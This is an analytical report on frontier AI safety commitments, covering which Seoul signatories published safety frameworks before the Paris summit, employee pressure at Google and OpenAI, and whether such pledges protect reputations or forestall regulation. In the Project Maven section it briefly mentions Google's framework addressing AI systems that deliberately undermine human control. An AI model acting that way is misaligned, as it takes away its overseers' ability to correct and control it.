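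The organisations on the list seem to have joined by several routes. British officials had already dealt with the seven companies they questioned in 2023. Cohere and IBM had signed the White House commitments, and Naver and Samsung Electronics are from South Korea, which co-hosted the summit. It is harder to guess how the other five came to join: xAI, France's Mistral AI, China's Zhipu.ai, and G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute (TII), both from the United Arab Emirates.

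Most signatories supplied a statement for the press release. OpenAI's Anna Makanju welcomed a step towards "broader implementation" of practices like its own Preparedness Framework. OpenAI had an obvious reason to sign, since a company that already has a policy gains when its competitors must write one. Dan Hendrycks, xAI's safety adviser, hoped the pledges would help lay the foundation for domestic regulation. Meta's Nick Clegg talked mostly about open release of models and asked for "continued streamlining of international initiatives". Cohere's chief executive, Aidan Gomez, named misinformation, data security, bias and human oversight as the most pressing concerns, although the pledges were about severe risks. His statement foreshadowed the framework that Cohere published nine months later, even though companies write such statements for show.

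Companies risked little by signing in May 2024. The framework was not due for almost nine months, and they had just seen that missing an earlier promise had few consequences. Four developers had agreed at the Bletchley summit to let the British government's AI Safety Institute test models before release. According to Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit*, Politico reported in late April 2024 that three of them had not yet given that access. However, outsiders can spot a missing framework more easily than a private test that never happened.

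Companies also had some reason to expect scrutiny at the Paris summit. The day after they signed, 27 countries and the EU agreed to work on shared risk thresholds in time for the summit, according to the UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*.

### What had appeared by the deadline?

The table lists each original signatory's first framework. Its last two columns are based on METR's March 2025 comparison, which came after Anthropic and Google DeepMind had revised their policies. Some dates are approximate. METR's list of policies seems to be in order of publication, which helps date those of Naver, Cohere and Microsoft.

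| Signatory | First framework | Capability thresholds? | Conditions for halting development? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 19 September 2023 | Yes | Yes |
| OpenAI | 18 December 2023 | Yes | Yes |
| Google DeepMind | 17 May 2024 | Yes | Yes |
| Naver | Between Google DeepMind's and Meta's | No | No |
| Meta | 3 February 2025 | Yes | Yes |
| G42 | 6 February 2025 | Yes | Yes |
| Cohere | February 2025, probably after G42 | No | No |
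| Microsoft | February 2025, probably after G42 | Yes | Yes |
| Amazon | February 2025, probably the 9th or soon after | Yes | No |
| xAI | February 2025, a draft; METR's copy is dated the 20th | Yes | No |
| IBM | Only a summary of existing practices, by March 2025 | – | – |
| Samsung Electronics | Only a framework for AI that runs on devices, by March 2025 | – | – |
| Inflection AI, Mistral AI, TII, Zhipu.ai | None by December 2025 | – | – |

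Thirteen signatories had no framework when they signed. Seven of them had published one by March 2025, six of them in February. If each of the seven had picked a month at random from the 19 between the pledges and December 2025, the chance that at least six would pick February 2025 would be about one in seven million. This rules out coincidence, but the calculation treats the companies as independent, so it can't show whether the cause was the deadline or some other pressure that reached them all in the same month.

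When Meta published its framework, the online post *Meta Frontier AI Framework* predicted that several more would follow within a week, as companies tried to appear to be meeting the Seoul commitments before the Paris summit. G42's appeared three days after Meta's. Amazon seems to have finished its framework just before the summit, since the file name ends in "2-7-final-2-9". If those are dates, staff thought they had finished on 7 February and changed the text again on the 9th, the day before the summit opened.

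Several companies also named the pledges as the reason for their frameworks. Microsoft says its *Frontier Governance Framework* (2025) "has its genesis in" them. Meta (2025) described its framework as in line with the commitments it had signed in May 2024. The National's *Abu Dhabi's G42 launches new AI safety framework amid global concern* (2025) called G42's document a culmination of its Seoul pledge and the Bletchley Declaration. Keeping a promise makes a company look good, so these companies had an incentive to credit the pledges. But Microsoft could instead have presented its framework as its own idea.

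### Comparing companies

The deadline had less effect on companies that already had a policy. Google DeepMind revised its framework just before the Paris summit, but Anthropic had revised its policy the previous October, and OpenAI didn't revise its own until April. One would expect this if the deadline mattered, because all three had already kept the promise to publish one.

Amazon, Microsoft and Meta had policies that went further after the Seoul pledges than before. In October 2023, when British officials asked under what conditions it would be unsafe to continue, Amazon's *AI Safety Summit* reply described "risk-based approaches" to evaluating its models. By February 2025, Amazon had set capability thresholds, Microsoft was tracking the biological and nuclear risks missing from its earlier reply, and Meta had described a level of danger at which it would stop development. The British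 government had wanted such policies on both occasions, but at Seoul it got a public promise to produce them by a set date.

By the end of those 16 months, models were also more capable, three labs had published policies that others could copy, and METR was offering help. The comparison makes it likely that the deadline mattered, but it cannot separate the deadline's effect from the effect of policies having become easier to draft.

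Comparing companies that signed in Seoul with those that did not gives only weak evidence of the pledges' effect. Adobe, Apple, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI had all made the White House commitments but did not sign in Seoul, and none is among the 12 companies with policies on METR's list. Cohere, which joined the White House commitments in the same month as most of these, signed in Seoul and published a policy. But few of the non-signers were trying to build frontier models, so they had less to write about, and companies that already intended to write a framework were more willing to sign. METR also built its list around the pledges and could have missed a policy from a company that did not sign.

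Magic is a counterexample because it apparently published its policy before it signed. METR lists the policy ahead of Meta's, and the UK and Republic of Korea governments added new signatories to the official page only on 7 February 2025. Mistral AI signed at the start but missed the deadline, even though the summit was in its home country.

### Other explanations for February

Pending laws gave companies a reason to prepare a framework. *We Need to Avert an AI Safety Winter*, a commentary from the British security think tank RUSI, noted that first drafts of the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI were out by the time of the Paris summit. But the code was still a draft, so it doesn't explain why companies hurried to publish their frameworks the week of the summit.

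The two versions of Microsoft's framework show how laws affect the text. In 2025, Microsoft used its own criteria to decide which models to screen, including whether training had used more than 10^26 calculations. Microsoft's *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026) applies the screening to any model covered by frontier rules in laws such as those of the EU, California and New York. It keeps the sentence about Seoul. If legal compliance had been the main purpose in 2025, one would expect the first version to contain more references to legal requirements.

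Imitation probably explains much of the newer policies' design. METR concluded that the nine newer policies largely had the same components as the first three. Microsoft rated risks as low, medium, high or critical, as OpenAI had, and Amazon's term "Critical Capability Thresholds" is close to Google DeepMind's "critical capability levels". Researchers also influenced the design. Amazon's *Frontier Model Safety Framework* thanks METR for feedback during drafting, and G42 wrote its framework with METR and SaferAI, another organisation that works on AI risk. Neither influence explains when companies adopted these policies, because they could have copied Anthropic's at any time since 2023.

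Customer demand might explain the content of Cohere's framework, since Cohere sells to businesses and the framework centres on the risks they face. But it probably doesn't explain why Cohere, Meta and G42 all published their frameworks in the same week.

Pressure from the summit's hosts is a weaker explanation than it looks, because France had renamed the event the AI Action Summit and shifted its focus to investment. The researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh wrote in RUSI's *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?* that discussions of risk had been "excised" and that participants had to present company safety frameworks in hotels around the city. US Vice President JD Vance told delegates he was not there to talk about AI safety. Anthropic called the summit a missed opportunity and wanted governments to enforce the transparency of companies' plans.

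So companies met a deadline that the government in charge no longer seemed to care about. Perhaps they had finished most of the work before its interest faded, and publishing took little extra effort. They may also have worried about watchdogs, who could easily check which companies had published. Either way, the public promise still had some force after the ministers who announced it left office in Britain's July 2024 change of government.

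### Korean, Emirati and Chinese signatories

Naver published well before the rush, and its framework covers both loss of control and misuse, such as help with biochemical weapons. It has no capability thresholds in METR's sense, but it sets conditions for withholding a release. Samsung's document covers AI on its devices, a much narrower subject than it had promised to cover. Both companies had signed at a summit in their own country, where refusing would have been awkward. That may explain why they signed, but Naver still followed through more thoroughly than Samsung.

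The two Emirati signatories differed even more. G42 met the deadline with one of the fuller frameworks, which covered biological threats and cyberattacks. A model crosses one of its thresholds if it enables someone with only introductory biology experience to develop a biological weapon. TII's chief executive, Najwa Aaraj, had praised the pledges in Seoul, but TII had not published a framework by December 2025. Both organisations are based in Abu Dhabi, so pressure from their home government is unlikely to explain the difference unless it fell on only one of them. G42's work with outside experts may have mattered more. TII, like Mistral AI, emphasises models that anyone can download, and safeguards are harder to promise once other people control a model. However, Meta also released its models openly and still wrote a framework.

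Zhipu.ai was the only Chinese company among the original 16. Its chief executive, Peng Zhang, referred in the British press release to the "crucial responsibility of ensuring AI safety". Two other Chinese companies, 01.AI and MiniMax, joined later. None of the three had published a framework when METR compiled its list. The Chinese government took part in the Seoul discussions but did not sign the ministers' statement on risk thresholds, so these companies had less reason than most to expect their own government to ask about the pledge.

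Chinese companies also had a domestic alternative. In December 2024, 17 of them, including DeepSeek, made their own safety commitments through the Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance of China. These partly overlap with the Seoul pledges, for example on red-teaming and transparency. The timing, two months before the Paris summit, is equally consistent with the international pledges having encouraged a Chinese version and with a purely domestic origin. DeepSeek had not signed the Seoul pledges, so signing them was not a precondition for making safety commitments in China.

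### Substance or paperwork?

Nine days after the deadline, The Midas Project (2025), an AI watchdog group, graded the 16 signatories. It found that ten had not publicly fulfilled every part of the pledge and gave six of those ten an F. Anthropic got the highest grade, a B-, and the group considered the thresholds vague even at OpenAI and Microsoft. The grades are one campaign group's judgement, but METR's more neutral comparison also found large gaps. Of the seven signatories that wrote their first framework after Seoul, only Meta, G42 and Microsoft included conditions for halting development, although the pledge had mentioned development as well as deployment.

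Meta's framework shows how much discretion a company could leave itself. One of its scenarios is a fully automated attack on a well-protected corporate network, carried out quickly or for much less than criminals charge. If a model significantly helped with such an attack without making it possible, Meta would rate the risk "high" and not release the model until safeguards had reduced it. If the model "uniquely" made the attack possible and Meta could not reduce the risk, the rating would be "critical" and development would pause. Staff would then check whether anything else would prevent the attack from causing a catastrophe. If so, Meta would add new scenarios to the framework and assess the model again, which could bring the rating below "critical". Otherwise, development would stay paused until Meta found adequate safeguards.

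Meta would protect a "critical" model against theft only as far as was "technically feasible and commercially practicable". The online post that had predicted the February rush also pointed out that Meta measures a model's added danger against what people can already do with existing AI models, so a competitor's reckless release could make Meta's own model look acceptable. In *Meta's Frontier AI Framework*, the Center for AI Policy objected that the framework covers only misuse and leaves out the dangers of AI agents. It still found it refreshing that Meta, after campaigning so hard for openness, admitted that some models may be too dangerous to release, though it noted that publishing the framework was not entirely Meta's choice.

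Microsoft promised to pause development and deployment if it found a risk it could not sufficiently reduce. But it applied its full tests only to models with "frontier capabilities", which it defined as a significant jump beyond the existing frontier in one general ability, or a lead in most of them. This leaves a gap close to the loophole in the earlier White House commitments, because a Microsoft model that only equalled the best on the market could miss the definition, even though the Seoul text covers models that match the most advanced.

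Some frameworks improved. By December 2025, METR found that xAI had replaced its draft and added conditions for halting deployment, and that Nvidia, a later signatory, had conditions for halting development. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reported less encouraging results from the Future of Life Institute's July 2026 index, in which seven outside reviewers graded nine companies on 37 indicators. Meta had risen from sixth place to fourth, but xAI had fallen from fourth to seventh and received a failing grade. Mistral AI, which had signed in Seoul, and DeepSeek, which had not, also received failing grades. The index is only a rough guide to whether signing improved a company's conduct, because it covers far more than frameworks, and because the institute wants much stricter control of AI and its reviewers largely share its concerns.

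Amazon provides the clearest sign that a framework could change what a company did. In *Evaluating the Critical Risks of Amazon's Nova Premier*, published in July 2025, its researchers tested whether one of the company's largest models could help with weapons, cyberattacks and automated AI research. They used benchmarks, expert red-teaming and uplift studies, which measure how much better people perform a task with the model than without it. They concluded that the model was safe to release under the commitments Amazon had made in Seoul, though the paper says it made them in Paris. Amazon was judging its own model against thresholds it had written. Still, less than two years earlier, it had told the British government only that it used risk-based approaches.

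## How much have employees moved their companies?

Employees have made AI companies give up a military contract, rewrite their exit agreements and reinstate a dismissed chief executive. There is much less evidence that they forced companies to make any of the safety commitments of 2023 and 2024. Staff do not seem to have campaigned publicly for those commitments beforehand, although safety specialists inside the companies probably wrote much of the text.

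### Where the leverage comes from

Few people know how to build the most capable models, and competitors want to hire them, so a threat to leave can change a company's plans even if nobody goes. When OpenAI's board dismissed Altman in November 2023, an investor said competitors were "crawling all over" its staff (The Irish Times, *OpenAI board stands firm in face of staff revolt*, 2023). The head of Salesforce offered to match their salaries. Jason Schloetzer, who studies corporate governance at Georgetown University, warned in Fortune (2023) that a brain drain could derail OpenAI.

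Employees also know things that outsiders can't easily find out, such as whether a safety team received the computing power its company had promised. They can tell journalists, courts or lawmakers. And they affect recruitment, because candidates ask current employees what the company is like.

Employees can pressure a company by withholding their work, while protesters outside it have to persuade its customers, its regulators or the press. But employees also have more to lose, because labs pay them partly in shares. If they damage their company's prospects, they may damage their own savings.

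### Project Maven

The clearest case of employee influence came in 2018, five years before the White House commitments. In September 2017, Google had quietly won work on Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to label objects in drone footage. Its sales staff expected $15 million over the first 18 months and eventually $250 million a year, according to internal emails in The Intercept's *Leaked Emails Show Google Expected Lucrative Military Drone AI Work to Grow* (2018). They also hoped the project would help Google win a much larger Pentagon cloud contract.

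Journalists revealed the deal in March 2018. Gizmodo (2018) reported that nearly 4,000 employees signed an internal petition asking Google to cancel it and rule out future military work, and that about a dozen resigned. Diane Greene, who ran Google's cloud business, told staff that the contract was worth "only" $9 million. On 1 June she announced that Google would not renew the contract when it expired in March 2019. The Intercept (2018) noted that more than 700 academics had also called on Google to end it.

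Greene told the meeting that the backlash had been bad for the company, according to three people quoted in Engadget's *Google reportedly won't renew its controversial military AI contract* (2018). This is strong evidence that the backlash influenced the decision, because the executive in charge gave the reason to her own staff. The Washington Times (2018) reported that she also said it had always been an 18-month contract. That is true, but it doesn't explain why Google gave up follow-on work that its sales team had valued highly.

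The effect of staff pressure is harder to separate from that of press coverage. In September 2017, six months before the deal became public, Google Cloud's chief scientist, Fei-Fei Li, warned colleagues that it was "red meat to the media", so executives were already worried about Google's reputation. The petition and resignations kept the story in the news for three months and made it much more damaging.

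Days after Greene's announcement, Google published AI principles. It promised not to build weapons whose "principal purpose or implementation" was to injure people, or surveillance tools that violated internationally accepted norms. It also said it would continue to work with the military in areas including cybersecurity, training and recruitment. The petition had asked for much more. The principles would arguably have allowed Maven, since it labelled images for human analysts.

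CBS News' *Google Pledges Not to Use AI for Weapons or Surveillance* pointed out that Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, did not specify how anyone would hold the company to the principles. Google also kept a small connection to Maven. The Intercept (2019) reported in March that another company was taking over the work and would run some of it on Google's ordinary cloud servers.

### How long the weapons pledge lasted

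Google removed the pledge on 4 February 2025, six years and eight months after making it and two weeks after President Trump took office. *Google nixes language on weapons in AI principles* (Love, Solon and Alba, 2025) reports that the whole passage on applications Google would not pursue was gone. Google's *Responsible AI* said that AI had become a general-purpose technology and that democracies should lead in a global competition.

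In the same post, Google announced an updated Frontier Safety Framework, with new recommendations on security and on AI systems that deliberately undermine human control. Less than a week before the Paris summit, it had dropped a promise its employees had won and extended one that governments had asked for. The weapons pledge kept Google out of work that the Pentagon wanted to buy, while the framework did not obviously lose it any customers. But governments had also set a deadline for the framework, and the weapons pledge had no similar protection.

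Employees tried again in 2026, when Google agreed to let the Pentagon use its Gemini models on classified networks for "any lawful purpose". Almost 600 signed a letter against the deal, and about 1,000 eventually did, a quarter of the number who had opposed Maven. This time Google went ahead and told staff that it "proudly" worked with the military (Nolan, 2026, *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts*).

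Laura Nolan, a former employee who resigned over Maven, told Fortune that layoffs had weakened staff and that companies hoped AI might replace engineers. She added that after Maven, Google had closed many internal mailing lists and its internal social network, which made organising harder. A Google DeepMind researcher said many colleagues did not know about the deal.

Refusing the Pentagon had also become riskier. When Anthropic rejected similar terms, the Pentagon responded by labelling it a "supply chain risk" and ordering defence contractors to stop using its products. OpenAI, xAI, Microsoft, Amazon and Nvidia had all accepted such terms, so Google could point out that it was not the only company to do so.

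Employees still had some influence, however. OpenAI's own Pentagon deal led to dissent among staff, a customer boycott and at least one senior resignation. Altman apologised for a "sloppy and opportunistic" deal and said OpenAI would renegotiate parts of it. Customers were protesting too, so it is hard to say how much of this was due to staff.

### OpenAI in 2023 and 2024

OpenAI faced four episodes of staff pressure in under seven months and conceded most readily when the demands did not limit its products.

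| Episode | What OpenAI changed within weeks | What it did not change |
|---|---|---|
| Staff letter, November 2023 | Reinstated Altman, replaced most of the board and ordered an outside review | Its safety commitments |
| Departures of safety leaders, May 2024 | Closed their team and set up a board committee on safety, with Altman as a member | The shortage of computing power for their research |
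| Exit agreements, May 2024 | Dropped the threat to employees' shares and released most former staff from the ban on criticism | Bans on criticism that bound both sides |
| "Right to Warn" letter, June 2024 | Little beyond what it had already conceded | It did not adopt the letter's four principles |

OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman on Friday 17 November 2023. By the end of Monday, 747 of the company's 770 employees had signed a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft unless the directors reinstated him and resigned. Microsoft had offered to hire them all, which made the threat credible. Investors were also exploring legal action. On Tuesday the board agreed to take Altman back.

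OpenAI's employees showed great power, but they used it to remove directors who were trying to hold the chief executive, Sam Altman, to account. One of those directors, Tasha McCauley, said in testimony reported by The Mendocino Voice (2026) that the board had "real doubts" about whether it could trust what Altman told it. She also worried about the board's oversight when the stakes for AI safety were about to rise. The law firm WilmerHale, which a committee of the new board hired to review the events, blamed a breakdown of trust and found that the board's decision to fire Altman did not arise from concerns about product safety or the pace of development (OpenAI). Both accounts may be right, because directors can't oversee safety if they can't trust what the chief executive tells them.

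The letter is also poor evidence of what staff thought about safety. Employees had been expecting to sell shares at a valuation of about $86 billion, and Altman's dismissal put the sale at risk (Clark, Holmes and Victor, *OpenAI’s $86 Billion Share Sale in Jeopardy Following Altman Firing*). According to DailyAI's *OpenAI employees confess to using open letter as a bargaining chip* (2023), they had little desire to work for Microsoft. *End of an Era* reported that at least one signatory changed their mind after learning more.

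Altman told staff on his return that "we didn't lose a single employee" (OpenAI). In March 2024 OpenAI added three directors, a stronger conflict-of-interest policy and an anonymous whistleblower hotline. Rosie Campbell, who worked on safety at OpenAI, testified that the new directors did not have the same kind of safety experience as those they replaced. The outside review did not produce a written report, according to Tech Brew's summary of a New Yorker investigation.

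Six months later, Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, and Jan Leike left the company. They had led its Superalignment team, which worked on controlling AI far more capable than people. On 17 May 2024 Leike complained that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products" (Goldman and Kahn, 2024, *Top OpenAI researcher resigns, saying company prioritized ‘shiny products’ over AI safety*). OpenAI dissolved the team "almost instantly", according to Lawfare.

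In mid-2023, OpenAI publicly promised this team 20% of its computing power. The promise was itself a voluntary safety commitment, and Sutskever and Leike are the most likely people to have pushed for it, since they ran the team. But even Sutskever, the company's chief scientist, could not make OpenAI keep it. Sources quoted in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024) said the team never received the promised resources, and The New Yorker put its actual share at around 1–2%.

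The exit agreements were much easier to change. On the day of Leike's complaint, the news site Vox revealed that departing employees had to promise never to criticise OpenAI or acknowledge that the agreement existed. Those who refused to sign could lose shares they had already earned, probably worth millions of dollars, according to the passage quoted by Willison (2024). Altman apologised and said he had not known. *OpenAI Documents Reveal Punitive Tactics Toward Former Employees* presents that statement alongside Vox's later findings. Business Insider reported that leaked papers from April 2023 had Altman's signature and gave the company broad power over employees' shares.

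On 23 May, six days after the first story, OpenAI told former employees that it would not cancel their shares. It also released most of them from the ban, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024). OpenAI had clear reasons to act quickly. Current employees also owned shares and could imagine facing the same threat, the company had no good public defence, and dropping the clauses did not delay any products.

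On 4 June, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published the "Right to Warn" letter. They asked AI companies to:

- stop enforcing agreements that forbid criticism about risks
- provide an anonymous way to raise concerns with the board, regulators and independent experts
- support a culture of open criticism
- not retaliate against people who go public after other channels have failed

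OpenAI had met much of the first demand 12 days earlier, and its hotline partly met the second, although the hotline was internal.

The letter may have influenced Anthropic's scaling policy. In October 2024 the company added a promise not to use agreements that would discourage staff from publicly raising safety concerns. The promise closely resembles the letter's first demand, but the scandal over OpenAI's exit agreements could have prompted it without the letter.

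### Did staff campaigns come before the commitments?

Employees do not seem to have campaigned publicly for any of the main commitments of 2023 and 2024 before companies adopted them. Officials organised the White House commitments, Anthropic's chief executive worked on its scaling policy himself, and Google DeepMind wrote its October 2023 account of its safety practices at the British government's request.

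The timing is closer for OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, which came out a month after the boardroom crisis. But the crisis cannot explain the decision to have a framework, because OpenAI had announced the team that would write it 22 days before the board dismissed Altman. The crisis might explain a particular clause, such as the board's right to overrule management.

Leike's complaint appeared on the same day as Google DeepMind's framework and four days before the Seoul pledges. It came too late to explain the framework, and 16 companies and two governments are unlikely to have worked out the text of the pledges in four days. The complaint may have made it more awkward for OpenAI to refuse to sign, but the company had already published a framework and had little reason to refuse. The staff letter of July 2026 came too late to explain any of these commitments.

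Staff may have campaigned privately. Former OpenAI employees who criticised the company before 23 May 2024 risked losing their shares, so their silence about 2023 is weak evidence that there was no campaign. The lack of a visible campaign at Google is somewhat stronger evidence, because employees there had protested openly in 2018.

### Quiet influence

Safety staff probably had more influence by writing the policies than by protesting. OpenAI assigned its policy to Aleksander Madry's Preparedness team, and three Google DeepMind employees who work on safety and responsibility announced their company's framework. Specialists like these could decide which dangers to test for and how often, details that few executives or officials would have chosen on their own.

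This account explains how the policies were designed better than why the companies adopted them. An employee assigned to write a policy did not necessarily persuade the company to adopt one. The researchers at OpenAI and Google DeepMind who were already working on dangerous capabilities may have persuaded their leaders, but those leaders had hired them, perhaps out of existing concern about the same dangers. Messages showing who first proposed OpenAI's Preparedness team would help decide between these explanations.

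Quiet influence also depends on the right people staying. The economist Albert Hirschman pointed out in 1970 that the threat of leaving can strengthen a complaint, but that leaving removes the people most likely to complain. The former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo said in *Exodus at OpenAI* (Goldman, 2024) that nearly half of the company's staff working on the safety of highly capable AI had left within months. Meanwhile, OpenAI grew by nearly 1,000 people in about a year, to 1,700. Fortune (2024) reported that the newcomers often had backgrounds in product, sales and marketing. Late in 2024, OpenAI also closed Campbell's team, which studied how to prepare for highly capable AI.

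People who leave can still influence the industry from elsewhere, as Anthropic's founders did after leaving OpenAI. Leike joined Anthropic within weeks of resigning from OpenAI, which strengthened a competitor's safety research. In April 2025, 12 former employees filed a brief in Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, according to Fortune (2025), though one of the most critical, Todor Markov, worked for Anthropic by then. *Ex-OpenAI employees sign open letter to California AG* (Goldman, 2025) reported that former employees also asked California's attorney general to act against OpenAI's plan to become a more conventional company. Twelve days after that report, OpenAI dropped its plan to end control by its non-profit. The former employees supplied inside knowledge and credibility, but the attorneys general of California and Delaware had the power to block the plan.

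## Were the commitments meant to protect reputations or forestall regulation?

OpenAI has at least twice pointed to voluntary safety measures while arguing against binding rules, in Europe and in California. The measures were therefore useful for resisting regulation, but OpenAI may have adopted them for other reasons. Concern for reputation probably played some part in most of the commitments, but this motive is even harder to isolate because a responsible company would make many of the same promises as one that wants to look responsible.

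### What each motive predicts

Commitments meant to protect a company's reputation are aimed at customers, recruits, investors and the public, while those meant to forestall regulation are aimed at lawmakers. Innes and Sam (2008), economists who studied voluntary cuts in pollution, list some related motives, including avoiding future liability, deterring boycotts and attracting fewer inspections. Attracting fewer inspections could have mattered to OpenAI in July 2023, when the FTC was already investigating it.

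| | Reputation | Forestalling regulation |
|---|---|---|
| Wording | Promises that customers and journalists can easily understand | Promises that resemble the duties in a proposed law, without its penalties |
| Timing | After bad press, or after a competitor's promise | While a bill is advancing |
| Compliance | Best where outsiders can see it | Enough to satisfy lawmakers, and less once the bill has failed |

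A scandal can damage a company's reputation and prompt a bill, so a promise made the following month could be meant to protect the company's reputation, forestall regulation, or both. The motives are easier to separate when a bill fails but the public stays worried, or when a company publicly promises safety while privately lobbying against a safety law.

### When does a promise pay?

*Self-Regulation and Social Welfare* (Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett, 2000) explains how companies can forestall regulation. Campaigning for a law takes time and money. If companies clean up enough voluntarily, the remaining harm may not be worth a campaign, and no law follows. The economists used membership of conservation groups to measure the threat of regulation, and found in US data that companies released smaller amounts of toxic chemicals when the threat grew.

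In a simplified version of this logic, a company adopts a voluntary measure if:

v < (p₀ − p₁)R + b

Here v is the cost of the measure, p₀ is the chance of regulation without it, p₁ is the chance of regulation with it, R is what regulation would cost the company, and b is the gain to its reputation.

Suppose a safety measure costs a company $20 million and regulation would cost it $100 million. The measure lowers the chance of regulation from 40% to 26%, which saves the company $14 million on average. It also improves the company's reputation, which is worth another $8 million. The total benefit is $22 million, so the company adopts the measure. Neither motive would have been enough alone, so it makes no sense to ask which was the real one.

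Now suppose the bill fails, and the chance of regulation drops to 10% without the measure and 6% with it. The benefit falls to $4 million plus $8 million, well below the cost. If the company has to pay that cost every year, it has a reason to abandon the measure. But if the reputational gain were $25 million, the company would keep the measure even with no threat of regulation.

R can also be negative, because a law may hurt a company's competitors more than the company itself. Lyon gave an example in Regulation's *Green Firms Bearing Gifts* (2003). DuPont was the leading producer of CFCs, chemicals that damage the ozone layer. After new evidence of the damage appeared in March 1988, DuPont volunteered to stop making them by 1999. Its promise suggested to governments that a ban was affordable, and by June 1990 they had agreed to end production by 2000. DuPont was well ahead in developing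 substitutes and gained more than any other company. In this case, p₀ − p₁ and R are both negative, so their product is positive.

Amodei's description of scaling policies as a prototype for regulation fits this second pattern, in which a promise makes a law more likely. A company might want the law because it believes the law is needed, or because the law would burden its competitors. Critics made the latter charge, of regulatory capture, again in 2026. A company that intended its promise as a step towards a law wasn't making it to forestall regulation.

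Lyon also observed that industries tend to regulate themselves when the threat of a law is strong, while governments tend to sponsor voluntary programmes when the threat is weak and they cannot get anything stricter. The White House commitments look more like a government programme. In July 2023 the labs had little federal legislation to forestall, although an executive order was on its way and the EU's AI Act was well advanced.

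### Free-riding on a joint pledge

A joint pledge, unlike a single company's promise, lets each company leave compliance to the others. Suppose seven companies promise to take the same $20 million measure, and the 14-point fall in the chance of regulation depends equally on all of them. Each company's compliance lowers the chance by two points, which is worth $2 million to that company and $14 million to the seven together. If outsiders can't tell who is complying, a company gets the $8 million reputational gain just for signing, and by skipping the measure it saves $20 million and loses only $2 million. If all seven skip it, lawmakers may eventually notice that the pledge has achieved nothing.

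*Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (Han, Lenaerts and colleagues, 2021) uses a mathematical model to show that penalties can change this calculation. In the model, teams race to build a powerful AI system. Working safely is slower and costs more, while working unsafely risks a disaster that wipes out a team's winnings. If unsafe work is 1.5 times as fast and the risk of disaster is between about 33% and 78%, the teams would do better collectively by working safely, but competition pushes them to take the risk.

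In the model, teams can promise each other to work safely, and only those that promise and then cheat face a penalty, which slows them down. Such promises made safe work more common when the risk was in that range, without punishing openly risky work when the whole group benefited from speed. The result depends on someone being able to detect and punish cheating. Nobody had that power over the White House signatories, except that the FTC might have brought a case against them for deceiving consumers.

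### The chemical industry's pledge

The US chemical industry tried a pledge without penalties in 1989. A leak at Union Carbide's plant in Bhopal, India, had killed thousands of people earlier that decade, and the share of Americans who viewed the industry favourably fell from 30% in 1980 to 14% in 1990. The Chemical Manufacturers Association responded with Responsible Care, a programme that all its members had to join. Members promised to follow more than 100 management practices but set their own targets, so a company could meet the requirement to reduce waste by using less paper in its offices. Each company assessed its own progress, and when researchers studied the programme about a decade later, the association had not expelled anyone for falling short.

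King and Lenox, in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, compared members with non-members using pollution reports from 3,606 facilities between 1987 and 1996. They weighted each chemical by toxicity and adjusted for facility size and product type. Larger and better-known companies were more likely to be members, as one would expect if they joined to protect their reputations. Companies that polluted more than others in the same line of business were also more likely to be members, perhaps because they had the most to gain from looking like everyone else.

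Members of Responsible Care did not reduce their pollution faster than non-members. King and Lenox found in some calculations that members were slower, but the difference was no longer statistically significant once they controlled for fixed differences between companies. The industry's total toxicity-weighted emissions fell by nearly half, but the improvement sped up after 1990 only among non-members, so anyone who looked only at the total could easily have credited the programme by mistake. King and Lenox suggested that Responsible Care might have drawn public attention to the non-members.

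Companies that found it hard to cut pollution might have been keener to join, which would make the programme look worse than it was. *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?* (Gamper-Rabindran and Finger) corrected for this, partly by using facts about a company's other plants to predict whether it would join. It covered 2,735 plants between 1988 and 2001 and still found no benefit from membership. In some calculations, members' plants increased their air pollution per employee by 7–9% relative to similar plants outside the programme.

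The chemical industry wanted both to regain the public's trust and to head off government intervention, according to Lyon. King and Lenox thought this choice of aims was part of the problem, because a trade association can improve an industry's reputation without changing what the industry does. They contrasted Responsible Care with a similar programme in nuclear power, which seems to have reduced the risk of accidents. The nuclear programme was backed by a government regulator that could inspect a plant and order it to shut down. The chemical industry later moved in the same direction. It defended itself in The Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002) by saying that it had replaced the old codes and added a mandatory security programme with outside verification.

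AI companies' scaling policies share the main weaknesses of Responsible Care, since each company chooses its own thresholds and largely judges its own compliance. They are also harder to check, because US law made chemical plants report their emissions and outsiders had nothing comparable for AI models in 2023 and 2024. But there are far fewer frontier labs than chemical companies, so each one's behaviour is more noticeable. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger cite a theoretical study in which some companies free-ride on a pledge, but enough others comply to keep it credible because they would suffer most from the law that followed its collapse. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic could plausibly be in that position.

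### OpenAI and the EU's AI Act

OpenAI was citing its safety measures in its lobbying of the EU before any of the main commitments existed. *OpenAI Lobbied the E.U. to Water Down AI Regulation* (Perrigo, 2023) is based on documents from the European Commission. The draft AI Act placed strict duties, including transparency and human oversight, on "high risk" systems. In September 2022 OpenAI sent officials a seven-page paper arguing that GPT-3, a forerunner of ChatGPT, was not high-risk in itself. The company described its safeguards at length, called its approach "industry-leading", and complained that the proposed wording might cover all its general-purpose systems despite such measures. Daniel Leufer of the campaign group Access Now summed up the argument as "trust us to self-regulate".

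The paper is better evidence than a press release because OpenAI wrote it for officials and did not publish it. Still, it does not prove that OpenAI offered safety measures in exchange for lighter rules. A Commission source told Perrigo that OpenAI's staff talked about their safety work at a meeting that June but did not use it to argue for less regulation. OpenAI said that policymakers had requested the paper. Some of the paper's proposals also had a plausible safety purpose, such as letting developers fix a dangerous system without waiting for a long official assessment.

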